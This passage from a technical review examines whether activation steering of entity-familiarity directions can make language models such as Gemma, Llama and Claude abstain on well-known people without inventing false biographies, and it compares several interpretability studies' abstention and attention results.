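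The directions work in the chat model even though the SAE was trained only on the base model. Ferrando and colleagues infer from this that fine-tuning reused an existing familiarity signal when it taught the model to decline. The orthogonalised model, which can no longer write the unknown-entity direction, abstains less on names it doesn't know. This is probably the best evidence for the inference, because it doesn't depend on adding an oversized steering vector.

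The effects were similar but weaker in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the known-entity direction did not lower abstention in Llama.

The near-total figure also depends on how one counts abstentions. When Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions with $\alpha = 400$, phrase matching classed 92.3% of the replies as abstentions, while a language model judge classed 79.0% that way. They instructed the judge to count any reply with a substantive answer as an answer, even if it also contained a disclaimer, and phrase matching can't make that distinction.

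### The evidence on known people

The figure of nearly 100% is for entities that Gemma 2 2B did not know. For those, the model should abstain, and steering only has to stop it from guessing. To hide Michael Jordan, steering must stop a correct answer that the model would otherwise give with confidence. That could easily be harder, so the rate for obscure players doesn't establish how often steering would succeed.

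The main evidence on abstention for known people is a single example from Ferrando and colleagues. When asked where LeBron James was born, the unaltered model correctly answered Akron, Ohio. After steering with the unknown-entity latent, it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces. That reason makes little sense, since a birthplace doesn't change, and the reply doesn't state that the model lacks information about James. The chat model uses the same stock phrase for unfamiliar names, so the steering seems to have triggered its usual response to an unknown player, though a user might reasonably think the model was following a privacy policy.

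Neither the main text nor the appendices give an abstention rate on known entities for either Gemma model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added a chart based on 100 questions about known entities, because the unaltered model already abstained so often on unknown ones that there was little room for an increase. They report that steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention, but the bars have no printed values, so there is no exact rate for known people in any of the three models.

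### More steering does not mean more abstention

Ferrando and colleagues also show how $\alpha$ changes the replies to one question about Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At $\alpha = 100$, it gave only Germany. At 200 and 300, it replied that it lacked access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name.

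At 500, within the range used for the main experiment, the model instead described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. It declined again at 600 and asked for the correct spelling at 700. From 800 to 1,000 it changed his name to Leo Barnhart and called him a soccer player, with stray characters at the start of the reply.

The results from this one question show that abstention doesn't always increase with steering strength, but they aren't enough to establish where the useful range lies. An engineer who steers harder because the model still answers questions about a person may cause it to invent a profession instead of abstaining. That would be particularly bad for someone who had asked for false statements about them to stop.

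### What happens to attention

To find out why the model stops answering, Ferrando and colleagues looked at the attention heads that carry attributes from the name token to the end of the prompt. Head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 matter for all four entity types in Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer-18 head promotes tokens including "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while the layer-20 head promotes tokens including "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promote words connected with Jamaica and reggae.

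In the unaltered model, these heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. To see how steering could change that, consider how a head decides where to look. At the end of the prompt it forms a query vector $q$, and for each token $i$ it computes a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ from the residual stream, where $W_K$ is a matrix of learned weights. The score and the resulting attention are

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

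where $m$ is the length of the list of numbers in $q$. (This leaves out some details, such as how the head takes word order into account.) Adding $\alpha d$ at the name token changes that token's score by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\alpha\,(q \cdot W_K d)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

if one also ignores the rescaling described earlier. When $q \cdot W_K d$ is negative, the name gets less attention. Suppose the name scores 2 and the only other token scores 1, so that the name receives 73% of the attention. If steering lowers its score to 0, its share drops to 27%, and the head copies correspondingly less from the name to the answer.

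Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents act through the keys in this way. To test the outcome, they steered only at the name token and measured attention to it in later layers. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the names of known entities, and the known-entity direction increased attention to the names of unknown ones. This is stronger evidence about known people than the abstention experiment provides, because the researchers used known entities in every test of the unknown-entity direction.

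A statistical check compared each steering direction with ten random latents on 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which average attention changed in the expected direction and by significantly more than it did with the random latent.

| Direction added | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity (attention should rise) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
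| Unknown-entity (attention should fall) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity latent barely reduced attention. The second-ranked latent reduced it much more, and by more than the random latents did in 9 of 10 comparisons. In this model, the latent that best separates names evidently did not have the most influence over attention.

So attention probably explains part of the abstention, but I doubt it explains all of it, and the design of the two experiments is also a reason for caution.

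The attention tests used much weaker steering, with $\alpha = 100$ in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. In the Barnhorst example, 100 was too weak to produce an abstention. The abstention experiment also added the direction at the end-of-instruction tokens, right before the answer, where it could trigger the stock reply without affecting how any head reads the name. Che and Li's replication fits this explanation, since an equally large change at the name token alone raised abstention much less than steering through to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with a latent that had little measurable effect on attention still raised abstention.

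The researchers measured where the heads attend, but not what information reaches the answer. Lower attention should mean that less information about "basketball" gets through, but a small amount may be enough for the model to name the sport, especially for someone as famous as Jordan.

Steering with the unknown-entity latent happens around layer 15, which is too late to stop earlier MLP layers from adding attributes at the name token.

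### Asking the model whether it knows the name

Abstention shows only indirectly whether the model recognises a name, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked it directly, "Are you sure you know the player LeBron James? Answer yes or no". They used the same template for other names and entity types. They steered at the name token and compared the model's logits (raw scores) for "Yes" and "No". A difference of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive difference means "Yes" is more likely.

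Adding the unknown-entity direction to prompts about known entities lowered the difference. Adding the known-entity direction to prompts about unknown entities raised it, though the researchers describe this effect as slight. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

Reducing the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits doesn't necessarily change the answer. If it fell from 6 to 4, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" would fall only from 99.8% to 98.2%. The test also has a poor baseline, because the unaltered Gemma 2 2B favours "Yes" even for entities it doesn't know. An engineer who wanted the model to deny knowing Jordan would have to overcome that bias as well as the familiarity signal.

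## Does a change of normal size have the same effect?

The steering that makes Gemma 2 2B abstain raises the unknown-entity latent's activation to about 118 at the name token. Che and Li measured a median activation of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 on 400 unedited questions about unknown entities.

This casts doubt on what the steering results show. Abstention might normally depend on the latent, in which case steering makes Jordan look unfamiliar and the model abstains as a result. Or the push might be so large that it disturbs later layers in ways no ordinary prompt does, and the disturbance happens to produce the stock reply. In that case, steering the latent would still cause abstention, but the model's own judgement of familiarity would depend on something else.

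To tell these apart, an engineer has to keep the latent within its natural range, meaning the values it takes on unedited prompts.

### Setting the latent to an ordinary value

Che and Li first checked that the published findings held up. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. When they repeated the published steering, the model abstained 79% of the time, compared with 33% for the unaltered model. Abstention rose by between 42 and 52 percentage points for each entity type.

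They then took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the unknown-entity latent to one of two values, at the name token only. The first was high but natural, near the 95th percentile of unedited readings on a separate set of questions. The second was the value the published steering reaches.

| Unknown-entity latent | Reading at the name token | Abstentions in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 148 (37.0%) |
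| Set to a high natural value | 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) |
| Set to the value steering reaches | 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) |

The natural value added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so the true effect could easily be zero and is unlikely to be much more than four points. The unnatural value added 12 points.

Those 12 points are also well short of the 46 that the published steering added, probably because that steering covers the tokens after the name as well. (The two experiments used different questions, but drew them from the same pool.)

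Edits within the natural range can change what Gemma does. Che and Li set their refusal direction to its average value on prompts that tell the model to refuse, at one token in one layer, and refusals rose by 29 points. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edits within the normal variation of Gemma 3's residual stream changed how confident the model claimed to be. The latent's failure is therefore more informative than it would be if all edits of this size were too small to work.

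The known-entity latent failed a different test. Some entities have a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma answered 11.2 points more accurately when the question used the common name, and the latent's value was also higher. Copying that value into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while copying the whole residual stream at the same token and layer recovered 10.6 points. Whatever makes the common name work better is therefore present at that token, but not in the latent. However, the residual stream also contains attributes of the entity, and these, rather than familiarity, may account for the recovered accuracy.

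Other kinds of steering show the same gap between the effects of large and natural-sized edits. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense or translating English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At natural size, the vectors did almost nothing. The researchers chose settings where steering worked well, so their results are about how successful steering works, not how often steering succeeds.

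### Exchanging values between two names

The experiments so far edited prompts about unknown entities, or tried to make a rare name behave like a common one. Making the model treat Michael Jordan as unknown requires the reverse, editing a prompt about a known person. Che and Li's exchange experiments are the closest measured test of that.

They matched each known entity with an unknown one of the same type and asked the same kind of question about both. For instance, they might pair a question about where LeBron James was born with one about where Leo Barnhorst was born. *Installation* copies the signal's value from the unknown name into the prompt about the known one. If the signal is enough to produce abstention, the model should treat the question about James much as it treats the one about Barnhorst. *Removal* copies the value from the known name into the prompt about the unknown one.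 If the model's abstentions depend on the signal, it should then answer more often.

Let $A_K$ and $A_U$ be the unedited abstention rates on known and unknown entities, and $A_K^{\text{edit}}$ and $A_U^{\text{edit}}$ the rates after the exchange. The results are shares of the natural contrast $A_U - A_K$:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A_K^{\text{edit}} - A_K}{A_U - A_K}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{A_U - A_U^{\text{edit}}}{A_U - A_K}$$

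A share of 1 means the exchange reproduced the whole difference between known and unknown names, and a share of 0 means it had no net effect.

*Rescue* tests the signal's role less directly. The researchers edit an earlier layer so that the model treats an unknown name as more familiar and abstains less. They leave that edit in place and restore the signal to its original value at a later layer. If the model abstains more again, the earlier edit must have worked at least partly through the signal. The rescue share is the fraction of the lost abstentions that this step restores.

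The table gives results for the two published latents and for Che and Li's class-mean directions.

| Signal | Natural contrast | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 148 | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 148 | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Class-mean direction, Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 148 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
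| Class-mean direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 179 of 400 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Unedited Gemma abstained on 45 of the 148 questions about known entities and 86 of the 148 about unknown ones, a difference of 41. When the unknown-entity latent was set to its value for an unknown name, Gemma abstained on 13 questions it had previously answered but answered 8 on which it had abstained, a net gain of 5 abstentions. Doing the same with the known-entity latent, which lowers its value, gave a net gain of 2.

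These figures are rough because they come from only 148 pairs. The interval for the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the latent could account for a third of the contrast or none of it, but very probably not most of it.

The natural differences are also small compared with the published steering. On average, the unknown name's reading was 4.59 units above the known name's. A push of about 16 makes up that difference, while the published steering used a push of 400.

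Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit is evidence on the other side, because it lowered abstention a lot without an oversized change. The edit covered the whole network, whereas Che and Li's removal changed one token in one layer. So the unknown-entity direction may matter more across the whole network than these exchanges suggest.

A class-mean direction can capture more of the difference between the two groups than a single latent does. In Gemma, it still didn't account for most of the contrast, with a net gain of 11 abstentions out of 41. In Llama, installing the direction raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280 of 400, close to the 299 on unknown ones.

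That is the best evidence so far that an edit of natural size can make a model treat known entities as unknown. But the concealment is incomplete, since Llama still gave substantive answers to 120 of the 400 questions about known entities (30%) after the edit. The share of 0.89 makes the effect look more complete because it is measured against how Llama treats names it really doesn't know, and Llama answers a quarter of those questions too.

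If the exchange method were too weak, it could give low shares even for signals a model does use. Che and Li checked this on grammar in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They exchanged 147 SAE features, across six layers, that help the model choose between "is" and "are". Installation and removal both gave shares of about 0.95. But an edit that matched the requested SAE readings more exactly lowered the installation share to 0.80, because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's description of it.

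### Why removal can fail where installation works

Llama's results look contradictory because the direction seems to be enough to cause abstention, yet abstention hardly seems to depend on it. Setting the direction to its unknown-entity value almost reproduced the natural abstention rate, but removing that value from unknown names lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287.

Redundant signals would explain both results. Suppose a model abstains whenever at least one of three signals marks a name as unfamiliar. For an obscure player, all three are on, so the model still abstains when one is switched off. For Jordan, all three are off, so switching one on is enough to make the model abstain. The intervention would then induce abstention but fail to remove it, even though the signal works the same way in both cases.

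Gemma's class-mean direction had the opposite pattern, which would fit a model that needs several signals together before it abstains. Removing one signal would then stop an abstention, but adding one to a familiar name would rarely cause an abstention. Che and Li note that both arrangements are possible. They add that later layers may also compensate for an edit, as other researchers have found in ablation studies. They did not test which explanation holds.

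Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* provides some independent support for redundancy in Llama. It identified a direction in the same Llama model for declining to answer because of a lack of knowledge. A probe on the model's activations separated the two conditions with perfect accuracy on held-out examples, but removing the direction had little effect on behaviour.

Installation is the relevant operation for hiding a known person, so Llama's weak removal result doesn't count against it. The removal result would matter for stopping the model from abstaining on obscure people. By the same reasoning, an engineer limited to natural values in Gemma might have to change several signals together.

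### Detecting unfamiliar names without controlling the reply

Familiarity signals are easy to find because many quantities differ between known and unknown names, but these quantities may not all affect the reply. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about things that do.

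From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers steered with a class-mean direction built from the same distinction, the model refused less often and invented more. An SAE latent in layer 22 fired on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times left the refusal rate unchanged. That latent may act too late, because it comes after the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that carry attributes to the answer. Its failure therefore doesn't show that an earlier latent would fail.

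Galeone and colleagues mainly measured the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. They built both from the model's output weights, using lists of words that tend to open a reply. The cosine of the angle was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. A cosine of 1 would mean identical directions, and 0 a right angle. They treat this small, steady value as a sign of the gap between detecting and controlling.

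The value may say more about the word lists. The detection direction promotes "I" and "It" and opposes "The", while the refusal direction promotes "I" and opposes "The" and "It". With ten words in one direction and eight in the other, two shared words that agree and one that conflicts would give

$$\cos = \frac{1 + 1 - 1}{\sqrt{10 \times 8}} \approx 0.11$$

even if the vectors for different words were equally long and completely unrelated. Since the researchers used the same lists for every model, some of the agreement between models is to be expected. The steering failures don't depend on this calculation and are the stronger evidence.

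Galeone and colleagues then turned the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction and steered with the result. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on plausible ones, while only one of 55 questions about real things was falsely refused as a result. This selectivity is useful for preventing hallucination, their goal, but it suggests the edit may not hide a real person, because it left nearly all the well-known facts intact. The edit also transferred poorly between models. The useful strength was 15 in Gemma, 5 in Qwen and 1 in Llama (with the sign reversed, since Llama already refused), and the edit worked less well on the larger Gemma 2 9B. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had only 20 to 55 questions.

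*Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B without steering. It used 3,369 questions, about a third of which had no settled answer because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe on the residual stream distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy by layer 15. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and, by the post's counts, about 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had almost no relation to whether a question could be answered. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones it answered scored slightly higher on the researcher's measure of unanswerability than the ones it declined.

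This is weaker evidence about people than it might seem. Whether a question has an answer is different from whether a name is familiar, and a probe could partly rely on how such questions are worded. The model may also have been right to abstain on some answerable questions because it didn't know the answers. A small language model labelled the replies, and only 15 were checked by hand.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a latent similar to the published entity latent in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. This latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew.

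### Accepting an unnatural edit

A company that only wants its chatbot to stop discussing a particular person may not care whether the edit works through the model's usual mechanism, as long as it works. By that standard, the published steering's 79% is a success, even though the latent's failure at natural values still matters to researchers.

Edits that overshoot normal levels can work best. *MoRFI* (2026) describes edits meant to reverse a shift that training had caused in a model's latents. The best edits pushed the latents far past their original levels, and accuracy still improved on held-out questions. The paper suggests that later layers may correct for imprecise edits. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report in *Where Confabulation Lives* that steering along directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities can change a model's behaviour with minimal disruption.

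Still, an edit's effects are harder to predict when we don't know how it works. The forum post *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for the invented Michael Batkin, and added them to a prompt about Batkin's sport. At twice the features' normal strength, "basketball" rose from a probability of 3.4% to 12.5% and became the top prediction. At five times, it fell to 1.6% and the top prediction was "course". Ablating all 4,697 features on the Jordan prompt lowered "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%. But ablating the same number of random features lowered it about as much, so a large edit can seem specific to a person when it only damages the model.

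Steering also changes behaviours other than the target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one behaviour at a time and scored the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, even though they limited the strength to keep the text fluent. Random directions had almost no effect on the scores, so the side effects came from the specific steering directions.

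The side effects of steering were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions can't reveal this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever direction is used to steer, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A better method, which estimates how an edit spreads through the layers, correctly predicted whether a flagged behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

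Ong and colleagues steered at every token of every prompt. An edit that applies only when a certain name appears should reduce the model's overall performance less, because it would leave other conversations unchanged if its trigger worked properly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives an example of a faulty trigger. One of its methods was meant to correct only dishonest text in Llama 3.3 70B, but it misclassified neutral tokens and corrected them too. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, fell by 16 points.

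Testing an oversized edit is also harder. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) searched for ordinary prompts that would give a model the same internal state as steering does, and found evidence that none exist. If they are right, even thorough tests of the unsteered model can't establish how it will behave when steered, so the engineer has to test the steered model separately.

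Using values taken from real names along Llama's class-mean direction made the model abstain on 70% of questions about known entities, so this direction may avoid some of these problems. But Che and Li point out that a natural value along one direction doesn't guarantee that the model's overall state is natural. They also stopped each reply after 32 tokens, so we can't tell from their figures whether Llama would have gone on to answer after declining.

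## Does the model abstain or invent?

Suppressing a familiarity signal doesn't determine what the model writes instead of its usual answer. If a user asks an edited model who Michael Jordan is, it could give four kinds of reply, shown here with made-up examples.

| Outcome | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Clean abstention | "I have no information about anyone called Michael Jordan." |
| Hedge | "Michael Jordan may be an athlete, but I can't confirm any details." |
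| Invented biography | "Michael Jordan is a Canadian architect, born in Halifax in 1958." |
| Correct answer despite the edit | "Michael Jordan is a retired basketball player who won six titles with the Chicago Bulls." |

A person who asks for erasure wants the first. Phrase matching of the kind Ferrando and colleagues used could mistake the hedge for it.

### Abstention by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

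The most detailed account of how a model comes to abstain or answer is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLP layers using 30 million features. These features are similar to SAE latents, but they predict what the MLP layers will add to the residual stream.

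For a given prompt, the researchers could trace which features raise or lower others and draw the result as an attribution graph. The graph describes a model that imitates Claude, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

Two of the prompts were about Michael Batkin, a name Claude doesn't recognise. In one, the researchers left out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, and had Claude complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It continued with pickleball and briefly described the game. In the other, they kept the formatting and asked Claude to name Batkin's sport in one word. Claude ignored the word limit and apologised that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

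In the graph for the apology, features related to sport push the model to name one, and a competing group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features usually fire when the assistant disputes a question's premise or lacks the information to reply. In this prompt, they have two sources of activation:

- Features that respond to almost any prompt in the conversation format, whatever it asks.
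- A group of "unknown name" features, which respond to the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names.

Claude starts with a tendency to decline, and any name initially strengthens it. Something has to cancel that tendency before the model can answer.

When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Claude replied "Basketball". In that graph, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Every feature in the group was inactive or weaker than for Batkin.

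If all models worked this way, suppressing recognition would be a natural way to hide a person, because the model should return to its default of abstaining once the inhibition stops.

### A familiar name without the fact

The same mechanism can cause hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

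The "known answer" features were off for Batson, and the "can't answer" features produced the abstention. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. The researchers propose that Claude recognised Karpathy's name, and that this inhibited the abstention even though the model lacked the specific fact. It then guessed a plausible paper from his field.

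They tested the account by changing the features in Claude while it ran.

| Question about | Unedited reply | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Abstains | Known-answer and known-entity features activated | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Correct | Known-answer features inhibited | Sometimes replies with words of uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
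| Michael Jordan's sport | Correct | Unknown-name features activated | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Abstains | Known-answer features activated | Invents a paper, with a stronger effect at higher activation |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | False | Known-answer and known-entity features substantially inhibited | Eventually abstains |

Each experiment used a single prompt, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The experiments in the second and third rows come closest to hiding a known person, and neither produced a clean abstention. The reply "Hypothetical" is at most a hedge. Asking for a one-word answer may have encouraged such replies, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Batkin prompt also asked for one word and the model still gave a full apology.

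Lindsey and colleagues add that the interventions had to be quite strong relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they identified capture only part of the mechanism. Earlier in the paper, they define inhibition as setting a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than setting it to zero.

### Why Karpathy was easier to hide than Jordan

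Inhibiting familiarity led to an abstention for Karpathy but only to occasional uncertain words for Jordan. One difference is that Claude had a correct answer ready for Jordan, and a simple sum shows why that could matter. Let $r$ be the default push towards declining, $f$ the amount that familiarity subtracts from it, and $g$ the push towards the best answer available. The model declines when

$$r - f > g$$

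The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce the pattern.

| Question | $r$ | $f$ | $g$ | Unedited reply | Reply with $f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 4 | 5 | 6 | Correct | Correct |
| A paper by Karpathy | 4 | 2 | 3 | Invented | Abstains |
| A paper by Batson | 4 | 0 | 2 | Abstains | Abstains |

Removing all of Jordan's familiarity raises the push to decline from −1 to 4, but the push towards "basketball" is still 6. To make the model abstain, an engineer would have to drive $f$ below −2, past anything that switching the features off could achieve. (The real experiments were less tidy, since Claude's familiarity features for Karpathy also needed substantial inhibition.)

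If this is roughly right, the best-known people should be the hardest to hide with this method. An edit should also work better if it lowers $g$ as well, by weakening the fact before it reaches the answer. But when $r$ is small, lowering $g$ risks making the model replace the true answer with a guess instead of abstaining.

### Comparison with Gemma 2 2B

Ferrando and colleagues reported near-total abstention in Gemma 2 2B for unknown entities, which partly explains why their result seems to conflict with Claude's tendency not to abstain on Jordan. The evidence on known people in that Gemma model is mostly one reply about LeBron James.

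But one reply is still more than Claude gave, so the mechanism probably matters too. Activating Claude's unknown-name features strengthens one of the signals that make it decline, but Jordan's known-answer features presumably still inhibit the same "can't answer" group. Changing both should therefore work better than changing either alone.

The attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, so they can't show any effect of familiarity on where the attention heads attend. In Gemma, the unknown-entity direction reduces attention to known names, which would lower $g$. If Claude has a similar mechanism, the features that control it could be missing from the groups that Lindsey and colleagues edited.

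Edit size is a less likely explanation, because both experiments needed strong edits. A better test of these ideas would be to steer one model on prompts about many known people and count how often it abstains.

### Steering famous athletes in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka (2026) reports such an experiment in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. The prompts, written in Polish, asked Google's Gemma-4-12B who each of the athletes from Brzezinka's earlier study of the Bielik models was (42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated). Gemma was the only available model that already declined some questions.

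The familiarity direction $d$ was the average residual stream for famous athletes minus the average for the obscure and fabricated ones, taken at the end of the prompt in layer 30 and scaled to length one. While the model generated its answer, Brzezinka added

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}} \cdot d$$

to the residual stream $h$ at every position in that layer, where 3,840 is the number of entries in $h$. A negative $\alpha$ makes a name look less familiar. Since $\sqrt{3840}$ is about 62, the strongest push reported, $\alpha = -24$, has a length equal to 39% of $h$. The steering in Gemma 2 2B used a vector about twice as long as the residual stream.

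| Athletes | Steering | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | $\alpha = -24$ (less familiar) | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure | $\alpha = +8$ (more familiar) | 81% | 0% |
| Fabricated | $\alpha = +8$ (more familiar) | 64% | 0% |

The refusal rate for the famous athletes rose steadily as the steering got stronger. With 42 athletes, the 95% interval for the final refusal rate is 92% to 100%. When Brzezinka sampled five replies per athlete with some randomness, the average refusal rate was 97.6%. Steering in the opposite direction made the model write fluent biographies of people it had no information about, including people who didn't exist.

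Steering with random directions of equal length never produced a refusal. At the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect, random steering made every reply empty, repetitive, not in Polish or otherwise garbled. So the refusals depended on the particular direction, although this control doesn't rule out that a direction unrelated to familiarity could also produce them.

Brzezinka also built a refusal direction from layer 44, using the difference between unfamiliar athletes the model declined to describe and those it described anyway. Steering the model towards refusal along that direction had no effect for famous athletes. Subtracting the familiarity direction probably works better because it lowers whatever is higher for known names and raises whatever is higher for unknown ones. This fits the idea that both influences on whether the model declines have to change, but Brzezinka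 didn't separate their effects.

This is the highest abstention rate measured for well-known people in any of these experiments, and it shows that an edit can make a chat model abstain consistently across a group of them. But there is reason to expect a lower rate for someone like Michael Jordan, because the athletes were classed as well known based on their fame, not on whether Gemma had answered questions about them correctly. On a separate set of Polish people and places, only 25% of the answers Gemma gave were correct, even for the most viewed tenth. Many of the "known" athletes may therefore have been more like Karpathy than Jordan, with names Gemma recognized but few facts it could recall.

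On that second set, the model also refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to any judgement of familiarity. The same edit might therefore make Gemma abstain on an athlete but invent facts about a city.

Brzezinka notes further limits. The experiment used the same athletes to build and test the direction, which may have inflated the effect, although a direction built from some of the athletes separated the others almost equally well. Because the push was applied throughout the reply, the result also doesn't establish that the model ordinarily judges names the same way.

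### Models that answer by default

A base model has not been trained to decline, so $r$ is close to zero. Familiarity then has almost no refusal to inhibit, and suppressing it does not make the model decline. The model instead continues the text with the most likely answer, which will be correct if the person's attributes still reach the output, or a guess such as pickleball if the edit weakens them enough.

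Lindsey and colleagues got the invented pickleball reply by removing the conversation format from a finished chat model, so the same model can abstain with that format and invent an answer without it. They used an unfamiliar name and did not intervene on any features, so we can only infer how the model would respond about a known person whose recognition features were suppressed.

In Brzezinka's tests, the chat models Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B (another Polish-adapted model) never declined in 1,600 answers each, though a quarter of those answers were about things that don't exist. All three had internal signals that separated real names from fabricated ones, but they had no tendency to abstain that those signals could trigger. Brzezinka did not test whether familiarity steering could make these models abstain.

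Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined the other 147, all of which were about events after its training data ended. On 153 questions about obscure facts from before that cutoff, it gave 102 wrong answers and never declined.

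Qwen3-1.7B seems to abstain when given a recent date, but not when it simply lacks a fact, so there is little reason to expect it to abstain when suppressing these features makes a known person look unfamiliar.

Kazei also searched the 32,768 latents of an SAE for one that marks confabulation (a confident wrong answer) and found none, though latents for refusal were easy to find. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only as a special case, the reverse of Claude. The search covered one SAE at one layer, so a marker could exist elsewhere.

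The difference probably comes from fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly. Meta describes a training stage for the Llama 3 models in which developers find questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, then train it on generated refusals. Kazei found no equivalent stage in the reports for Qwen3 or Gemma, although the Gemma 2 report mentions some data that encourages refusals. Kazei acknowledges that these models also differ in many other ways, so a clean test would vary the training of one model.

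Gemma 2 2B falls between the other two. Kazei follows Ferrando and colleagues in describing abstention as the model's default, but the unedited model abstained on only about a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities. It has some tendency to decline to answer, which a strong intervention can amplify.

### An abstention that turns into an answer

Kazei then steered Qwen3-1.7B towards declining, using a direction from a probe that distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers. This pushes the model towards refusal rather than changing familiarity. Kazei added the direction once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model write its answer without further steering. The table gives the results for the strongest push, 1.8 times the average length of the residual stream vector, on 30 questions of each kind.

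| Unedited answer | Replies that opened like a refusal | Final reply judged a refusal | Final reply judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100% | 30% | 10% or less |
| Correct | 100% | 14% or less | 53% |

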